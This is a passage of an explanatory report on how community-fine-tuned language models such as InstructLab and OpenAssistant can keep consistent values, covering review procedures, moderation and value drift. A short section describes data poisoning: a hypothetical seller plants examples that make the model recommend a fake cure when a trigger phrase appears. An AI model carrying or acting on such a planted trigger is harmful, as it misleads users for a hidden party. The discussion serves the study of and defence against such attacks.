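# Keeping a model's values consistent when anyone can contribute to its fine-tuning

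## How many people can contribute to one model

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to write text. Companies make most of the well-known ones, and their staff decide how the model should behave, including what it refuses, how frank it is, and which moral assumptions its answers reflect. Some open projects share this work with contributors, meaning anyone outside the core team, who may submit example answers, ratings of answers, documents or a piece of trained model. A maintainer, meaning someone with authority to accept a contribution or release a model, decides what to include. Hundreds of people can influence one model this way. They will not all agree about how it should behave, and a few may want it to misbehave. Whether such a model can still hold one consistent set of values is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on how contributions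 are accepted and added.

### What contributors change

Developers train a language model in stages that need very different amounts of computing power. In pre-training, they run trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through a network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. *LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024) describes this as taking thousands of graphics processors months. The result is the base model, which a community project starts from. It can continue almost any text, but it may well follow a question with more questions.

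Fine-tuning is further training of the base model on a smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with an answer that somebody considers good, and training makes that answer more probable. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then either train a second model to predict those marks and train the language model to produce answers that score well, or adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. Both methods change the model's weights to reflect the judgement of the people who wrote or compared the answers.

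Fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training. For Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, Sudalairaj and colleagues count tens of thousands of human-written pairs and about a million comparisons. They say that pre-training has already supplied the abilities, and that a little supervised training is enough to bring them out and shape them. This makes fine-tuning a practical stage for volunteers to join, and it gives each of them more influence over the model. Fifty examples are a negligible share of the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, but among thirty thousand fine-tuning examples, they may be everything the model sees at that stage about how to talk to the family of a dying person.

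### An idea from open-source software

In December 2021 the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel published *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*. Raffel complained that small teams in rich corporations built most of the popular pretrained models, and that hardly anyone updated a model after its release. A loose community has contributed thousands of fixes to the programming language Python over the decades, and Raffel proposed developing models the same way. Contributors would propose small changes to the weights, and maintainers would test each change and accept or reject it. Someone would have to reconcile conflicting changes. A group that could not agree with the maintainers would fork the model, which means copying it and developing the copy separately.

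The essay illustrates this with an invented project, CLAMP, whose disputes are mild. The maintainers reject a method for shrinking the model because it lowers the score on a test of English by non-native speakers. They also decline a module for source code as outside the project's scope, and its makers fork the project. A test or a statement of scope settles each case, and nobody disagrees about what a good answer is. Raffel's 2023 version, *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, comes closer to addressing such disagreement. It cites the software-engineering researcher Christian Kästner's point that testers have to ask whether a model is acceptable, which is harder to define than whether it is correct. The article doesn't specify who has to find the model acceptable.

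Two projects in 2022 showed that collecting training data from many contributors, at least, could work. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) reports that almost 50 people wrote 2,052 templates, each of which turns the entries of an existing research dataset into plain-English requests with answers. Other contributors reviewed every template before it entered the common pool, and researchers fine-tuned a family of models, T0, on part of that pool. For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,616 tasks in 55 languages from 88 contributors and trained an 11-billion-parameter model on the collection. On 119 English tasks it had not seen in training, the model scored 9.9 points higher than OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The models from both projects are now outdated, but later projects also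 use their procedure of public submission, automatic checks and peer review.

### Three routes into a model

The simplest way for many people to contribute to one model is through a shared dataset. Contributors write or rate answers, the maintainers publish the collection, and developers fine-tune models on it. Two volunteer projects, OpenAssistant and Aya, worked this way. Contributing can take very little effort. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that records a user's chats with language models and lets the user rate them with a thumbs up or down. The chats stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can delete any of them. They then go to a server, where a script removes names, addresses and phone numbers, and the maintainers check each new version of the collection by hand before publishing it. *A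 Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 129 public datasets with more than 673 million entries, whose publishers range from ordinary users to research groups.

Contributors can write less, and a model more, when training data is built from a taxonomy, a tree of folders that sorts skills and knowledge. In the end folders, called leaves, contributors place a few seed examples, each a question with its answer. A teacher model, which is a language model that writes and often grades training data for another model, then produces many similar examples, usually called synthetic data because a model wrote them. Sudalairaj and colleagues designed the method, and InstructLab, a project led by Red Hat and IBM, opened it to the public. In the original design, one to three examples are enough to add a new task, and the final phase of training alone used 550,000 samples.

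People can also contribute without handing over any data. A contributor downloads the base model, fine-tunes it at home and uploads the result to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. Often the upload is only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the base model. Merging then combines the weights of several fine-tuned models or adapters into one model without further training. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that this works because fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so averaging the weights of two models with the same base tends to produce a model that performs well. Naively averaging networks that started from different random weights typically fails badly. Free tools such as MergeKit let people without much expertise try merging.

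For reviewers, the routes differ most in what they can read. They can read a submitted answer or the seed examples in a leaf, but hardly the hundreds of thousands of examples generated from the whole tree. An adapter is a file of numbers, and nobody can learn its author's opinions by looking at it, so the only practical way to check it is to run the model with the adapter and ask it questions.

### One contribution from submission to release

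Suppose a hospice nurse wants a community model to give better advice to relatives, and writes three seed examples for a taxonomy. In one, a woman asks whether to tell her father that his cancer is terminal, when the rest of the family wants to keep it from him. The nurse answers that he has a right to know and suggests ways to start the conversation. So far, the nurse alone decides what the examples contain.

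Reviewers and maintainers then decide whether to accept a submission. In Super-NaturalInstructions, a program first checked for missing fields and duplicate entries. One or two other contributors then read the submission and sent it back for changes, on average four to six times over several days. They checked whether the instructions were clear, sufficient, grammatical and concise. At InstructLab, reviewers inspected the examples by hand and checked that they were in the right folder. InstructLab's *Triaging contributions* also includes a label for topics that the project does not accept, so a submission on a sensitive subject might be rejected at this point. But most of these criteria concern form, and the nurse's examples would do well on them if the subject is allowed.

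Next, the teacher model generates more examples from the seeds. In the design of Sudalairaj and colleagues, it writes new questions similar to the seeds, discards irrelevant or harmful ones, answers the rest, and grades each answer from 1 to 3. The maintainers choose the teacher and write its instructions, so formally the decision is theirs. But the instructions assign a 1 to unsafe or unethical answers without defining either word, so whether candour towards a dying man counts as ethical depends on the teacher's existing norms. InstructLab included a trial of this step in its review and returned contributions that failed to their contributors. In a project that merges weights, somebody instead chooses which models to combine and in what proportions, and that person may never have spoken to the contributors.

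The maintainers who have the hardware train the model and decide how to mix and order the training data. In LAB, the model learns knowledge first and then skills, with earlier material mixed back in so that the model does not forget it. Maintainers also choose the tests. Raffel suggested running each changed model on a standing set of tasks, and in the merging procedure that Song and Zheng describe, developers evaluate the merged model on the tasks of all its source models. Neither procedure shows whether the model still follows the nurse's advice unless someone has written a test about terminal diagnoses.

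The maintainers also decide on releases, which are hard to take back. Raffel wanted numbered versions so that users could tell a small correction from a new model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues let contributors ask for their published chats to be deleted, but warn that someone will very likely have saved the old version by then.

### Value coherence and three ways to lose it

Another contributor might be a doctor from a place where the family usually hears a diagnosis before the patient does. In the doctor's example, a son wants to spare his frail mother the news of her terminal cancer, and the answer helps him do it gently. Both submissions are kind and well written, and different reviewers accept them in different weeks. After training, the model's advice depends on how the request is worded. It gives the nurse's answer to a user who asks whether a parent has a right to know, and the doctor's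 answer to one who asks how to spare a parent. Two siblings who disagree about telling the same parent could each get advice that supports their own view.

This model lacks value coherence, which means applying the same norms to like cases across topics, wordings, languages and releases. A coherent model can still be wrong. If it always advised concealment, it would be coherent, but the nurse would think it wrong every time. Coherence also doesn't require the same answer for everyone. A patient who has asked not to hear details is a different case, and a model could coherently tell every family to find out first what the patient wants. The definition is harder to apply across languages. If the nurse writes in English and the doctor in Japanese, the model's advice may differ between the two languages, and people would disagree about whether that is a defect or good manners.

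Varied wording does not cause the trouble by itself. Bach and colleagues encouraged contributors to write five to ten or more differently worded prompts for each dataset, partly to test whether a model trained on them would be less sensitive to phrasing. The dataset usually fixed the answer, so differently worded prompts could teach the same response. On a contested question, a contributor supplies both the wording and the answer, so the model can learn to associate that wording with that answer.

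The nurse's and the doctor's norms conflict. Neither person has done anything wrong, and a reviewer who looks at only one submission won't notice the conflict. Somebody has to choose between the norms or find an answer that covers both.

Almost anyone would agree that a malicious contribution is wrong, but it is hard to find because the contributor has good reason to make it look ordinary. Poisoning means submitting training material meant to make the finished model misbehave. For example, a seller of fake cures might submit sensible advice for families and include a few examples that recommend the product whenever a certain phrase appears.

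Value drift is a gradual change in a model's norms, over successive contributions or releases, that nobody decided on. It can happen without any disagreement or attack. If the nurse tells colleagues about the project and each release includes a few more of their examples, after ten releases the model may push families much harder to be candid than any maintainer intended, even though each decision to accept an example may have been reasonable.

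In practice, the three problems can overlap. A patient attacker may imitate drift, and an unsettled conflict may end in drift as whichever side contributes more gets its way. Distinguishing them is still useful because a remedy for one can be useless against another. For example, a filter for malice will not catch the doctor, and a vote on how to handle diagnoses will not stop the seller.

There are four main views on how a community should handle a model's values when many people contribute to it. The first is that maintainers should set the values and accept only contributions that fit them. The second is that volunteers should write and rate the answers, so that the model's norms come from many people's judgements. The third is that contributors should train separately on their own material and merge the results afterwards. The fourth is that a model doesn't need a single set of values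 and can legitimately answer different communities differently.

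## The view that maintainers should set the values

If a few maintainers decide what a model should value, contributors do not have to agree with one another, because the maintainers can reject anything that conflicts with what they have already accepted. InstructLab tried to run a community model this way from 2024 and wrote down rules for nearly every step.

### One model instead of many forks

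The project's backers wanted central control for a practical reason. The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM helped to found, complained that improvements to open language models were released as forks. Users had to pick the fork that suited them best, and communities had no established way to review or curate them. In the conference talk *Open Source Community Instruction-tuning of Large Language Models*, the IBM engineer BJ Hargrave also complained that developers who wanted to change an open model could only publish another fork, and that no model combined the community's work.

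InstructLab instead offered one public taxonomy and one model, which its team would retrain from the taxonomy. In IBM's description, people try the model, propose skills where it does badly, and find the approved skills in the next build. Red Hat hoped to attract experts from outside technology, on subjects from Beyoncé to professional law. It also promised better alignment, meaning accurate and unbiased answers that fit the values and goals of the model's "users and creators". That definition works as long as users and creators want the same thing. When they disagree, someone has to make the final decision, and at InstructLab the maintainers made it.

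There are good reasons for this view. A small group that approves every skill has at least a chance of noticing a conflict like the one between the hospice nurse and the doctor. Users know whom to complain to. Contributors who lose an argument can also train a separate model. InstructLab let anyone copy the taxonomy and add private material to do this, though it warned that the training might take a lot of computing power. Its maintainers kept the rules in the same repository as the examples and invited people to propose changes to both in the same way.

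### How InstructLab reviewed a contribution

Contributors tried out their examples on their own computers, then opened a pull request (a request to add files to a shared repository) on GitHub. They pasted in a question, the original model's response, and the response of a model fine-tuned on the new examples, so reviewers could compare the two responses.

InstructLab added an eight-item checklist for contributors to complete. Six items covered testing, formatting and paperwork, including requirements for at least five seed examples and a file naming the sources. In the other two, contributors confirmed that they had included no personal or confidential information and nothing from a list of topics to avoid, so they were the first to judge whether their own contributions were acceptable.

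A program then checked the file's format against a template defined in InstructLab's *Taxonomy Schema*, and checked that the file of sources existed and was not empty. People had to judge whether the sources were genuine.

If the format was right, an automatic scan checked for personal information; hate, abuse and profanity; and sexual material. It posted the result on the pull request. If it found a possible violation, it also linked to a report that highlighted the suspect passages and gave a confidence score for each.

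A knowledge contribution is a short file of excerpts, questions and answers, plus a pointer to a longer document in another repository, and the teacher model writes further training examples from that document. InstructLab scanned only the short file and left the linked documents for a later version of the tool. A contributor could in principle have passed the scan with a harmless file that pointed to an abusive document. Two other rules made this harder. The project accepted only Wikipedia articles as sources during a limited trial of knowledge contributions, and each pointer named one fixed version of the document, so nobody could quietly replace the text after review. But the document was usually a copy in a contributor's own repository, so somebody had to compare it with the Wikipedia article to be sure that they matched.

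People called triagers read the submission next. They looked again for personal and hateful content, and for answers that a chatbot had obviously written. They also judged whether the examples would improve the model, whether a language model could learn the skill at all, and whether the examples were in the right folder. The folder mattered because its name became part of the teacher's instructions. Triagers who were unsure could ask their colleagues or take the case to a public meeting, which the contributor was welcome to attend.

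Only approvers, a group separate from the triagers, could add a skill to InstructLab's taxonomy. Triagers sent them the submissions they thought should be rejected, and also had to send them every safety task and skill, however clear the case seemed. This safety rule is the most useful part of the procedure for keeping values consistent, because it put all the safety material in front of the same people. However, the triage guide gives approvers no standard for judging that material. It lists as reasons for rejection that the model can already do the task, that the examples are repetitive or incomplete, or that a chatbot wrote them, but it does not list conflict with an earlier contribution.

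A submission that passed triage went through a trial of data generation and then into a new build of the model, which the maintainers expected to take weeks. InstructLab's *Community Model Build Process* describes this process as of December 2024. The team chose which pull requests to include, generated the data, trained the model and ran two general tests, MMLU and MT-Bench. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. MT-Bench scores answers to open-ended requests out of ten, and the team wanted an average of about 7.1. Further tests covered the new knowledge and skills, and someone chatted with the model before publication to see whether it behaved as expected. None of the listed tests checked whether the model applied the same norm to the same case when the case was worded differently.

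### Topics closed to the public

The public could contribute knowledge and what the project called compositional skills, such as finding rhymes or summarising an email. Core skills, which were mathematics, reasoning and coding, were closed to public contributions. The archived taxonomy has eleven leaves of reasoning skills, all credited to IBM.

Company control did not make these leaves reliable. The leaf on reading tables has three seed examples, and two of the answers are wrong. In one, a sales table shows Product B ahead in the northern region, as stated in the question, but the answer names Product A. In the other, three people buy 10, 19 and 17 pieces of fruit on successive days, and the answer gives the third day as the one with the fewest. There is also an arithmetic example about how many subscriptions to OpenShift, a Red Hat product, a customer needs to buy. A mistaken or self-interested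 answer about how to treat people would be harder to spot than a wrong sum, and outsiders could not contribute a better one to this part of the tree.

In the parts open to contributors, InstructLab kept a long list of topics to avoid. The maintainers called work on complex social topics an area of active research that they did not want to take lightly. On religion, they accepted facts, such as the share of Christians in Nepal's 2011 census, but not arguments for or against any faith. On medicine and finance, they accepted general information, such as how mammals breathe or what laissez-faire economists believe, but not advice tailored to a person. They also refused political campaigning and lobbying, material on violence and self-harm, and anything that would help a machine make decisions affecting someone's rights, such as social scoring.

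Applying the list took judgement. It makes an exception for facts about religion but not for facts about "discrimination", yet the project accepts knowledge contributions on civil rights and ethics. A contributor could presumably describe what philosophers have written about lying, but probably not teach the model when to conceal a diagnosis. The maintainers also welcomed five-paragraph essays and arguments as writing skills, though it is difficult to write an argument without taking a position.

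The maintainers rejected adversarial questions and answers, which testers use to provoke a model into misbehaving. They gave no reason, but in an open project, an attacker could submit harmful examples and call them tests.

They also refused "guard rails", meaning skills that make a model decline or steer away from harmful requests. InstructLab expected its "upstream engineering team" to write these, explaining that community versions might conflict with underlying engineering decisions. This is a strong argument for the view, because a guard rail affects answers all over the tree. Suppose one volunteer teaches the model to refuse every question about doses of strong painkillers, and another, a hospice nurse, has written examples that explain to relatives how morphine works. Each contribution makes sense alone, but an engineer who knows how the whole model behaves can reconcile them better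 than either volunteer. The drawback is that the nurse, who knows where too much caution hurts people, had no way to change the guard rails.

### Jokes and poems

The maintainers ran into their clearest disagreement over jokes and poems, which hardly look sensitive. They received large numbers of them early in the project. These seemed to be what they had asked for, because InstructLab gave writing a limerick as an example of a skill and used a haiku folder to show contributors where to put their files.

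The maintainers found jokes and poems difficult to review. They wrote that jokes are "in the eye of the beholder" and that puns require a feel for nuance that native English speakers have. They came to think that they were "possibly unconsciously biasing our model". They tried and failed to reach a consensus on something general that would suit everyone. They then stopped accepting jokes and poems, as skills or as knowledge, though the limerick and the haiku folder stayed in the documentation alongside the ban. They also wrote a standard reply for triagers to send, in which they thanked contributors for work that might have taken a lot of time, gave their reasons, and said they might revisit the decision.

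The maintainers worried that many ordinary contributions, accepted one at a time, could give the model a particular sense of humour that no one had chosen. Nobody had attacked the project, and this could happen without anyone submitting anything offensive. The problem is close to value drift, and the fact that the maintainers noticed it counts in favour of the review. But they reported no measurements, so it is unclear whether the model's humour had changed or they only feared it would. They also didn't specify where the bias came from. It could have come from the contributors, who sent what they found funny, or from the reviewers, who accepted what they understood.

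The maintainers settled the disagreement over jokes by closing the topic, which is less encouraging for the view. Maintainers who set a model's values are supposed to decide when contributors disagree. These maintainers had the authority to declare that the model should explain its puns, or avoid jokes that depend on one culture, and to accept whatever fitted, but they chose not to. If a team cannot agree on which jokes are good, it will probably not find it easier to agree on when a doctor should lie.

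### Where the norms came from instead

Closing a topic prevents one kind of incoherence. The rule against tailored medical advice would probably have kept out both the nurse's examples and the doctor's, so the model would not have learned two contradictory answers. But two siblings could still ask the model whether to tell their mother that she is dying, and its reply would depend on the base model, the teacher and the company that ran the training.

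Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was the teacher for both of InstructLab's Granite models. Its safety grades for examples depended on how Mistral had trained it, and InstructLab's contributors had no part in that training.

The companies also wrote a system prompt, a standing text that comes before every conversation. InstructLab's *Model Card for Granite-7b-lab* gives the one it used in training for its main model of 2024. That prompt describes the model as "a cautious assistant" that is "helpful and harmless" and follows ethical guidelines, but it doesn't specify any. The prompt for the later community model, in InstructLab's *Model Card for Granite-3.0-8b-lab-community*, describes it as a Red Hat model whose main role is to be a chat assistant, and doesn't mention caution, harmlessness or ethics. The two cards don't show how much difference this made to the answers. But the change concerned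 the model's declared values more directly than anything in the taxonomy, and neither prompt was in the taxonomy for contributors to discuss.

In both model cards, InstructLab also warned that the model had no safety alignment and might produce problematic output. The maintainers had reserved work on guard rails for their own engineers, but they released the community model with no safety training beyond the teacher model's checks on the data. Contributors could report harmful answers, but the rules did not allow them to submit contributions to fix them.

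Norms can also enter through permitted topics. One accepted knowledge leaf covers Swifties, the fans of the singer Taylor Swift, using excerpts from Wikipedia. The first excerpt includes criticism of fans who publicised Swift's location or verbally attacked people who had maligned her, but none of the contributor's fifteen questions and answers mentions this. They present the fans as enthusiastic, loyal and good at solving puzzles, and say they helped bring about laws against bad practices in ticket sales. There is no reason to suspect bad faith, and the teacher model may have restored the criticism when it generated more questions from the full article. Still, choosing what to leave out is a judgement about what matters, and maintainers cannot catch it with a list of forbidden subjects.

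InstructLab therefore tested only a weak form of the view. Its maintainers controlled which submissions were accepted, but they did not publish how the model should behave on the subjects they had closed. A fuller version would include a written standard for hard cases, which approvers could apply to each submission and testers could turn into questions for each release. With such a standard, an approver could have told the nurse and the doctor that the model should first find out what the patient wants, and asked both to rewrite their examples. The model would then have a norm that someone had chosen. The standard would also make the maintainers' opinions much more visible and give contributors who disliked them something definite to object to.

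### What reached the taxonomy and the models

Even the weak form is hard to judge, because the archived taxonomy holds only five leaves from named contributors, compared with eleven from IBM. One contributor's username ends in "ibm", so at least one of the five may have come from inside a sponsoring company. Two of the leaves are knowledge, about Swifties and the black-capped chickadee, a North American bird. The other three are skills: listing synonyms, rewriting difficult text in simpler words, and replacing terms such as "master" and "slave" in writing about computers with more inclusive ones. Of the five, only the last openly takes a position on a social question.

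Interest in the repository was much larger than this suggests. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, counted 1,189 forks in April 2025, fourteen months after the repository was created. People normally fork a repository before they propose a change, but they also fork it to keep a private copy, so the number of forks is not the number of submissions. The maintainers used more than the five leaves. The build team could add a pull request to a model before it entered the main taxonomy, and the project's diagram shows a leaf on the constellation Phoenix that the archived tree no longer has. InstructLab also published a community dataset of about 13,900 rows, last updated in August 2024, which the team mixed into the community build.

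Releases fell well short of the plan. InstructLab intended to retrain its models at least weekly, and told contributors that they would see their changes in a model within days. It also promised on its home page that the InstructLab community model would receive the latest contributions regularly. In June 2026 the project's Hugging Face page listed seven models, three of which were copies of others in a different file format. Only one of the other four, Granite-3.0-8b-lab-community, had the community label, and it was last updated on 18 December 2024. InstructLab described it in the model card as the first release in a community-driven series whose training data would all be public or come from the community, but no second release followed.

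The three other models date from April to June 2024 and may include some public contributions, but they did not carry that label or its conditions. There was only one community release, so norms cannot be compared from one version to the next. The maintainers' procedure might have kept a model coherent through years of contributions, but it never had to.

### From community model to toolkit

On 2 September 2025 InstructLab (2025) announced that it would split the project into separate components and continue "primarily as a framework SDK for model tuning", meaning a set of tools for programmers (a software development kit). The stated reasons were technical: evolving needs, easier maintenance, better usability, and faster work on each part. The team encouraged people to follow the components at their new locations and linked to two, SDG Hub for generating synthetic data and Training Hub for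 training, both run by a Red Hat team. The announcement gave no new location for the public taxonomy.

A week later, on 9 September, the project archived the taxonomy, which made it read-only. By June 2026 it had also archived its core package, community repository, original data-generation library and user interface, but its training library remained open. The announcement does not mention the review process, the quality of contributions or disagreements about values, and there is no good evidence that any of these ended the community model. Slow reviews might have discouraged people, but so might the cost of training, a change of company strategy or better models elsewhere.

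Red Hat's commercial products moved in the same direction. According to Red Hat's *Release notes*, version 1.5 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI still included InstructLab's tools and a taxonomy to which customers could add their own knowledge. The *Version 3.0 release notes* describe the product as a platform for inference, which means running existing models. On its other platform, OpenShift AI, Red Hat deprecated tuning by InstructLab's method in version 2.25, marking it for future removal. *Support removals* says Red Hat removed it in version 3.0 and advises customers to move to other methods.

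Training Hub was in commercial use in 2026. Red Hat is phasing out a Training Hub runtime, a ready-made software environment for training jobs, in OpenShift AI 3.4 and promises guidance on replacements. A community could use these tools to build a shared model, but it would have to find its own contributors and reviewers and decide for itself what the model should value.

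## The view that volunteers should write and rate the answers

InstructLab's maintainers stopped accepting jokes because they could not agree on which ones were good. In OpenAssistant and Aya, the two volunteer projects, contributors made such judgements themselves by writing answers and rating or editing each other's. One argument for this approach is that it is more legitimate, because no company alone chooses the model's norms if thousands of people contribute their judgement. Another is that it keeps the answers consistent. Everyone follows the same guidelines and several people check each answer, so one person's odd opinions should have little effect.

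OpenAssistant began in January 2023 as an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, report that more than 13,500 volunteers worked on the first dataset, which has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. They admitted that some unsafe content might remain, but believed that the project's openness would let people filter the data transparently, "ultimately converging on the highest possible standards". Convergence is plausible for spam and threats, which nearly everyone wants to remove. It is much less clear that people who disagree about whether to tell a dying man the truth would converge, since two teams could filter the same data by different standards and end up further apart.

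### How a conversation grew

A volunteer started a conversation by writing a request. Other volunteers answered it as the assistant, and others continued as the user. Each message could have several replies, so the conversation branched into a tree. Any path from the first message to a later one reads as an ordinary conversation, although a different person may have written each turn.

The website split the work into single tasks, such as writing a request, writing a reply, labelling a message or ranking several replies. If a volunteer lost interest partway through a conversation, others could therefore finish it.

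Each tree began in a state called initial prompt review, in which volunteers labelled the opening request. If they judged it spam or otherwise unsuitable, the software marked the tree "aborted low grade" and removed it. Otherwise the tree entered the growing state, in which the website collected replies, labels and rankings until the tree was large enough to export. Moderators could halt a tree by hand. The settings changed over time. In those that Kilcher and colleagues published, each message needed three reviews and an acceptance score of 0.6, and the goal was nine messages per tree.

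Volunteers wrote so many requests that the website had to choose by lottery which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversation trees in the first dataset, 52,159 were single requests still waiting in the lottery. These unanswered requests made up nearly a third of the messages. Only about 10,000 trees were complete.

### Labels, points and the Trollboard

Volunteers labelling a message first decided whether it was spam. They also marked breaches of the guidelines, such as the wrong language, personal information, hate speech or sexual content, and rated the message's quality, creativity, humour, politeness and harmlessness on five-point scales. The software removed messages that several people had marked as spam, and moderators looked at the other breaches.

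At least three people then ranked the competing replies to a message, and OpenAssistant combined their rankings with a voting method. The project asked them to set aside their personal beliefs and judge how well each reply followed the guidelines, giving priority to accuracy and helpfulness. In theory, the ratings therefore measured how well an answer followed shared rules rather than how well it matched the raters' own values.

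This arrangement had an advantage over InstructLab's. If the hospice nurse and the doctor had answered the same question about a terminal diagnosis, their answers would have appeared side by side, and the people ranking them would have seen the conflict. But a son who asked how to spare his mother the news would have started a separate tree, where other volunteers wrote and ranked the replies. Nobody had the task of comparing the winning answers from the two trees, so only the guidelines could keep them consistent.

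Volunteers earned points for their work and competed on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. The project held back many of the points until others had judged the work. An assistant reply could gain many points if people ranked it highly, and lose them if people marked it as spam or voted it down. This encouraged volunteers to take care, but also to write what other volunteers would like.

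Moderators had a leaderboard called the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their messages had received. Users far outnumbered moderators, so moderators used the list to decide where to look first. They could delete one message or everything a user had written, at their discretion. Kilcher and colleagues call the Trollboard effective but give no figures. It would work best against people who annoyed others, since someone who wrote agreeable answers with a slight slant would hardly appear on it.

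Moderators also banned people they caught pasting in answers from ChatGPT and deleted their contributions. The software searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues concede that some copied answers probably got through. This matters because a copied answer reflects norms that OpenAI chose, even though it is presented as a volunteer's work.

### Warnings instead of refusals

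InstructLab's approvers had no written standard for hard cases. OpenAssistant had several pages of rules, and it invited volunteers to propose changes to them on GitHub.

The rules for dangerous subjects drew on informed consent, the principle in medicine that a doctor explains the risks and the patient decides. Many companies' models refused whole categories of request. OpenAssistant wanted its assistant to answer more of them, explain the danger, warn that a language model can be wrong, and advise the user to consult a professional before acting. Under these rules, the nurse could have explained to relatives how morphine works if the answer included these warnings. Raters were supposed to mark down answers that lacked the warnings.

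Volunteers still could not encourage violence, or provide information useful for self-harm if they had reason to suspect that the user intended it. They also could not write anything that broke the law of Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States or their own country. OpenAssistant asked the people who wrote requests to avoid any that the assistant could only refuse. This kept the dataset cleaner but left fewer examples from which a model could learn to refuse well.

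For questions of opinion, the assistant had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them. If the user pressed for a personal opinion, it had to explain that by default it had none. People with opposing views can follow this norm on contested questions. The nurse and the doctor could both have written an acceptable answer about whether families should tell a patient the truth. The norm helps less when the user has already decided. The son who wants to spare his mother is asking for help with a plan, and the rules do not settle whether the assistant should just help or first mention that she might want to know.

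The core team had written most of this before many of the volunteers arrived, so OpenAssistant still relied on maintainers' values. These were set out in a document that volunteers could read, apply and try to change.

### What the moderation test measured

To find out whether moderation worked, Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on 74,781 messages, of which volunteers or moderators had rejected 3,422. The rejected messages had higher average scores in all six categories. For obscenity, the average was 1.97 per cent for rejected messages and 0.57 per cent for those kept. The averages were 1.39 and 0.18 per cent for sexually explicit content, and 0.65 and 0.12 per cent for attacks on someone's identity. Kilcher and colleagues concluded that the moderation was effective.

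The test shows that the volunteers tended to delete nastier messages, but not how many nasty messages they missed. There were about 21 times as many retained messages as deleted ones, so if the scores are read as probabilities, roughly 410 obscene messages stayed in and 67 came out. The figure of 410 is probably too high, because a classifier gives small scores to a great deal of harmless text, but correcting it would have required people to reread a sample of the retained messages.

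The average toxicity scores are low even for deleted messages, and Kilcher and colleagues conclude that toxicity scores alone are not enough to decide what to remove. Moderators also deleted messages for factual errors or poor grammar, and deleting a message also meant deleting any harmless replies to it. The test covered English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, so it provides no evidence about moderation in Chinese or Thai.

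Its main limitation for studying values is that Detoxify detects only abuse. The nurse's answer and the doctor's would both score close to zero, as would a polite advertisement for a fake cure. A dataset full of contradictory advice could therefore have received a perfect result.

### From the dataset to the models

Kilcher and colleagues write that the models they trained followed the guidelines with "a high degree of consistency", but they report no measurement of this. They did test the OpenAssistant model on political questionnaires, asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. Its leanings looked more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's, though they call this result very preliminary. Even if it holds, varied leanings could come from a model that treats each question on its merits or from one that has learned different politics from different volunteers. Taking the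 majority answer also hides how often the model contradicted itself.

The ratings influenced what some models learned. The developers trained one model, built on the open base model Falcon-40B, using only the top-ranked conversations. They also trained models on the rankings, but these did not reliably outperform models trained on the answers alone. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the volunteers had ranked answers written by people, while earlier work at OpenAI had used rankings of a model's own answers.

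In another Falcon model, the volunteers' conversations supplied well under half of the training examples. The rest came from other datasets, including one whose answers a language model had written. The developers also limited the volunteers' conversations to 20 European languages, so the model was not trained on anything the Chinese and Thai volunteers had written about right and wrong. The developers made these sensible engineering choices without a vote by the volunteers.

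### Who the volunteers were

The claim to legitimacy depends on who took part. OpenAssistant advertised a survey on its Discord chat server and received 270 responses, about one for every 50 volunteers. Of the respondents, 89.1 per cent identified as male, and the median age was 26. About 40 per cent had never contributed to an open-source project before, and over 95 per cent were glad to have contributed to this one. Volunteers who had quit in annoyance were unlikely to still be on Discord to see the survey. It therefore gives only a rough picture of the volunteers, but sampling bias alone seems very unlikely to have made a balanced group appear nine-tenths male.

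A small number of heavy users also wrote a significant proportion of the dataset, and Kilcher and colleagues thought these users' values and interests were probably over-represented. A points system that rewards volume can only add to the imbalance. Three reviews per message offer some protection, but the reviewers came from the same pool of contributors.

Publicity also affected the mix. About 45 per cent of the messages in the first dataset are in English and 27 per cent are in Spanish. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the Spanish share to well-known figures in the Spanish machine-learning community who promoted the project. A few promoters can thus change whose judgement a model trained by volunteers reflects, without the project deciding to change it.

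### How OpenAssistant ended

In *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the software developer Simon Willison summarises a video of 24 October 2023 in which Yannic Kilcher, the project's founder, announced that OpenAssistant was shutting down. The team declared victory because other developers had used the dataset to train their models, but admitted that it could no longer justify the effort of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. Volunteers had taken over most of the judging, but the collection still needed people to organise the moderators and pay for the servers, so it ended when they stopped.

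The project then published a second dataset, which the nonprofit LAION, its host, describes as final. In its first release, OpenAssistant counted 10,364 trees ready for export, with 88,838 messages. *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* has 13,854 trees, with 135,174 messages, collected up to 5 November 2023. The number of Chinese messages, including those in unfinished trees, more than doubled to 11,205. Some other languages have very few messages in the finished trees, with 80 in Arabic, 12 in Indonesian and one in Bengali.

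The second release also shows roughly how much the project rejected. It lists 13,854 finished trees, 1,708 aborted for low quality and 3,089 halted by a moderator. Moderators may not have halted all 3,089, because the software applied the same label when more than 25 people had declined to reply to a message. A separate file holds 19,296 messages that moderators deleted or reviewers turned down. OpenAssistant notes that, apart from low quality, a frequent reason for deletion was a wrong language tag. Anyone who distrusts the moderators can read the rejected messages and make a different selection, which InstructLab's taxonomy did not offer in the same form.

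### Aya's speakers of 65 languages

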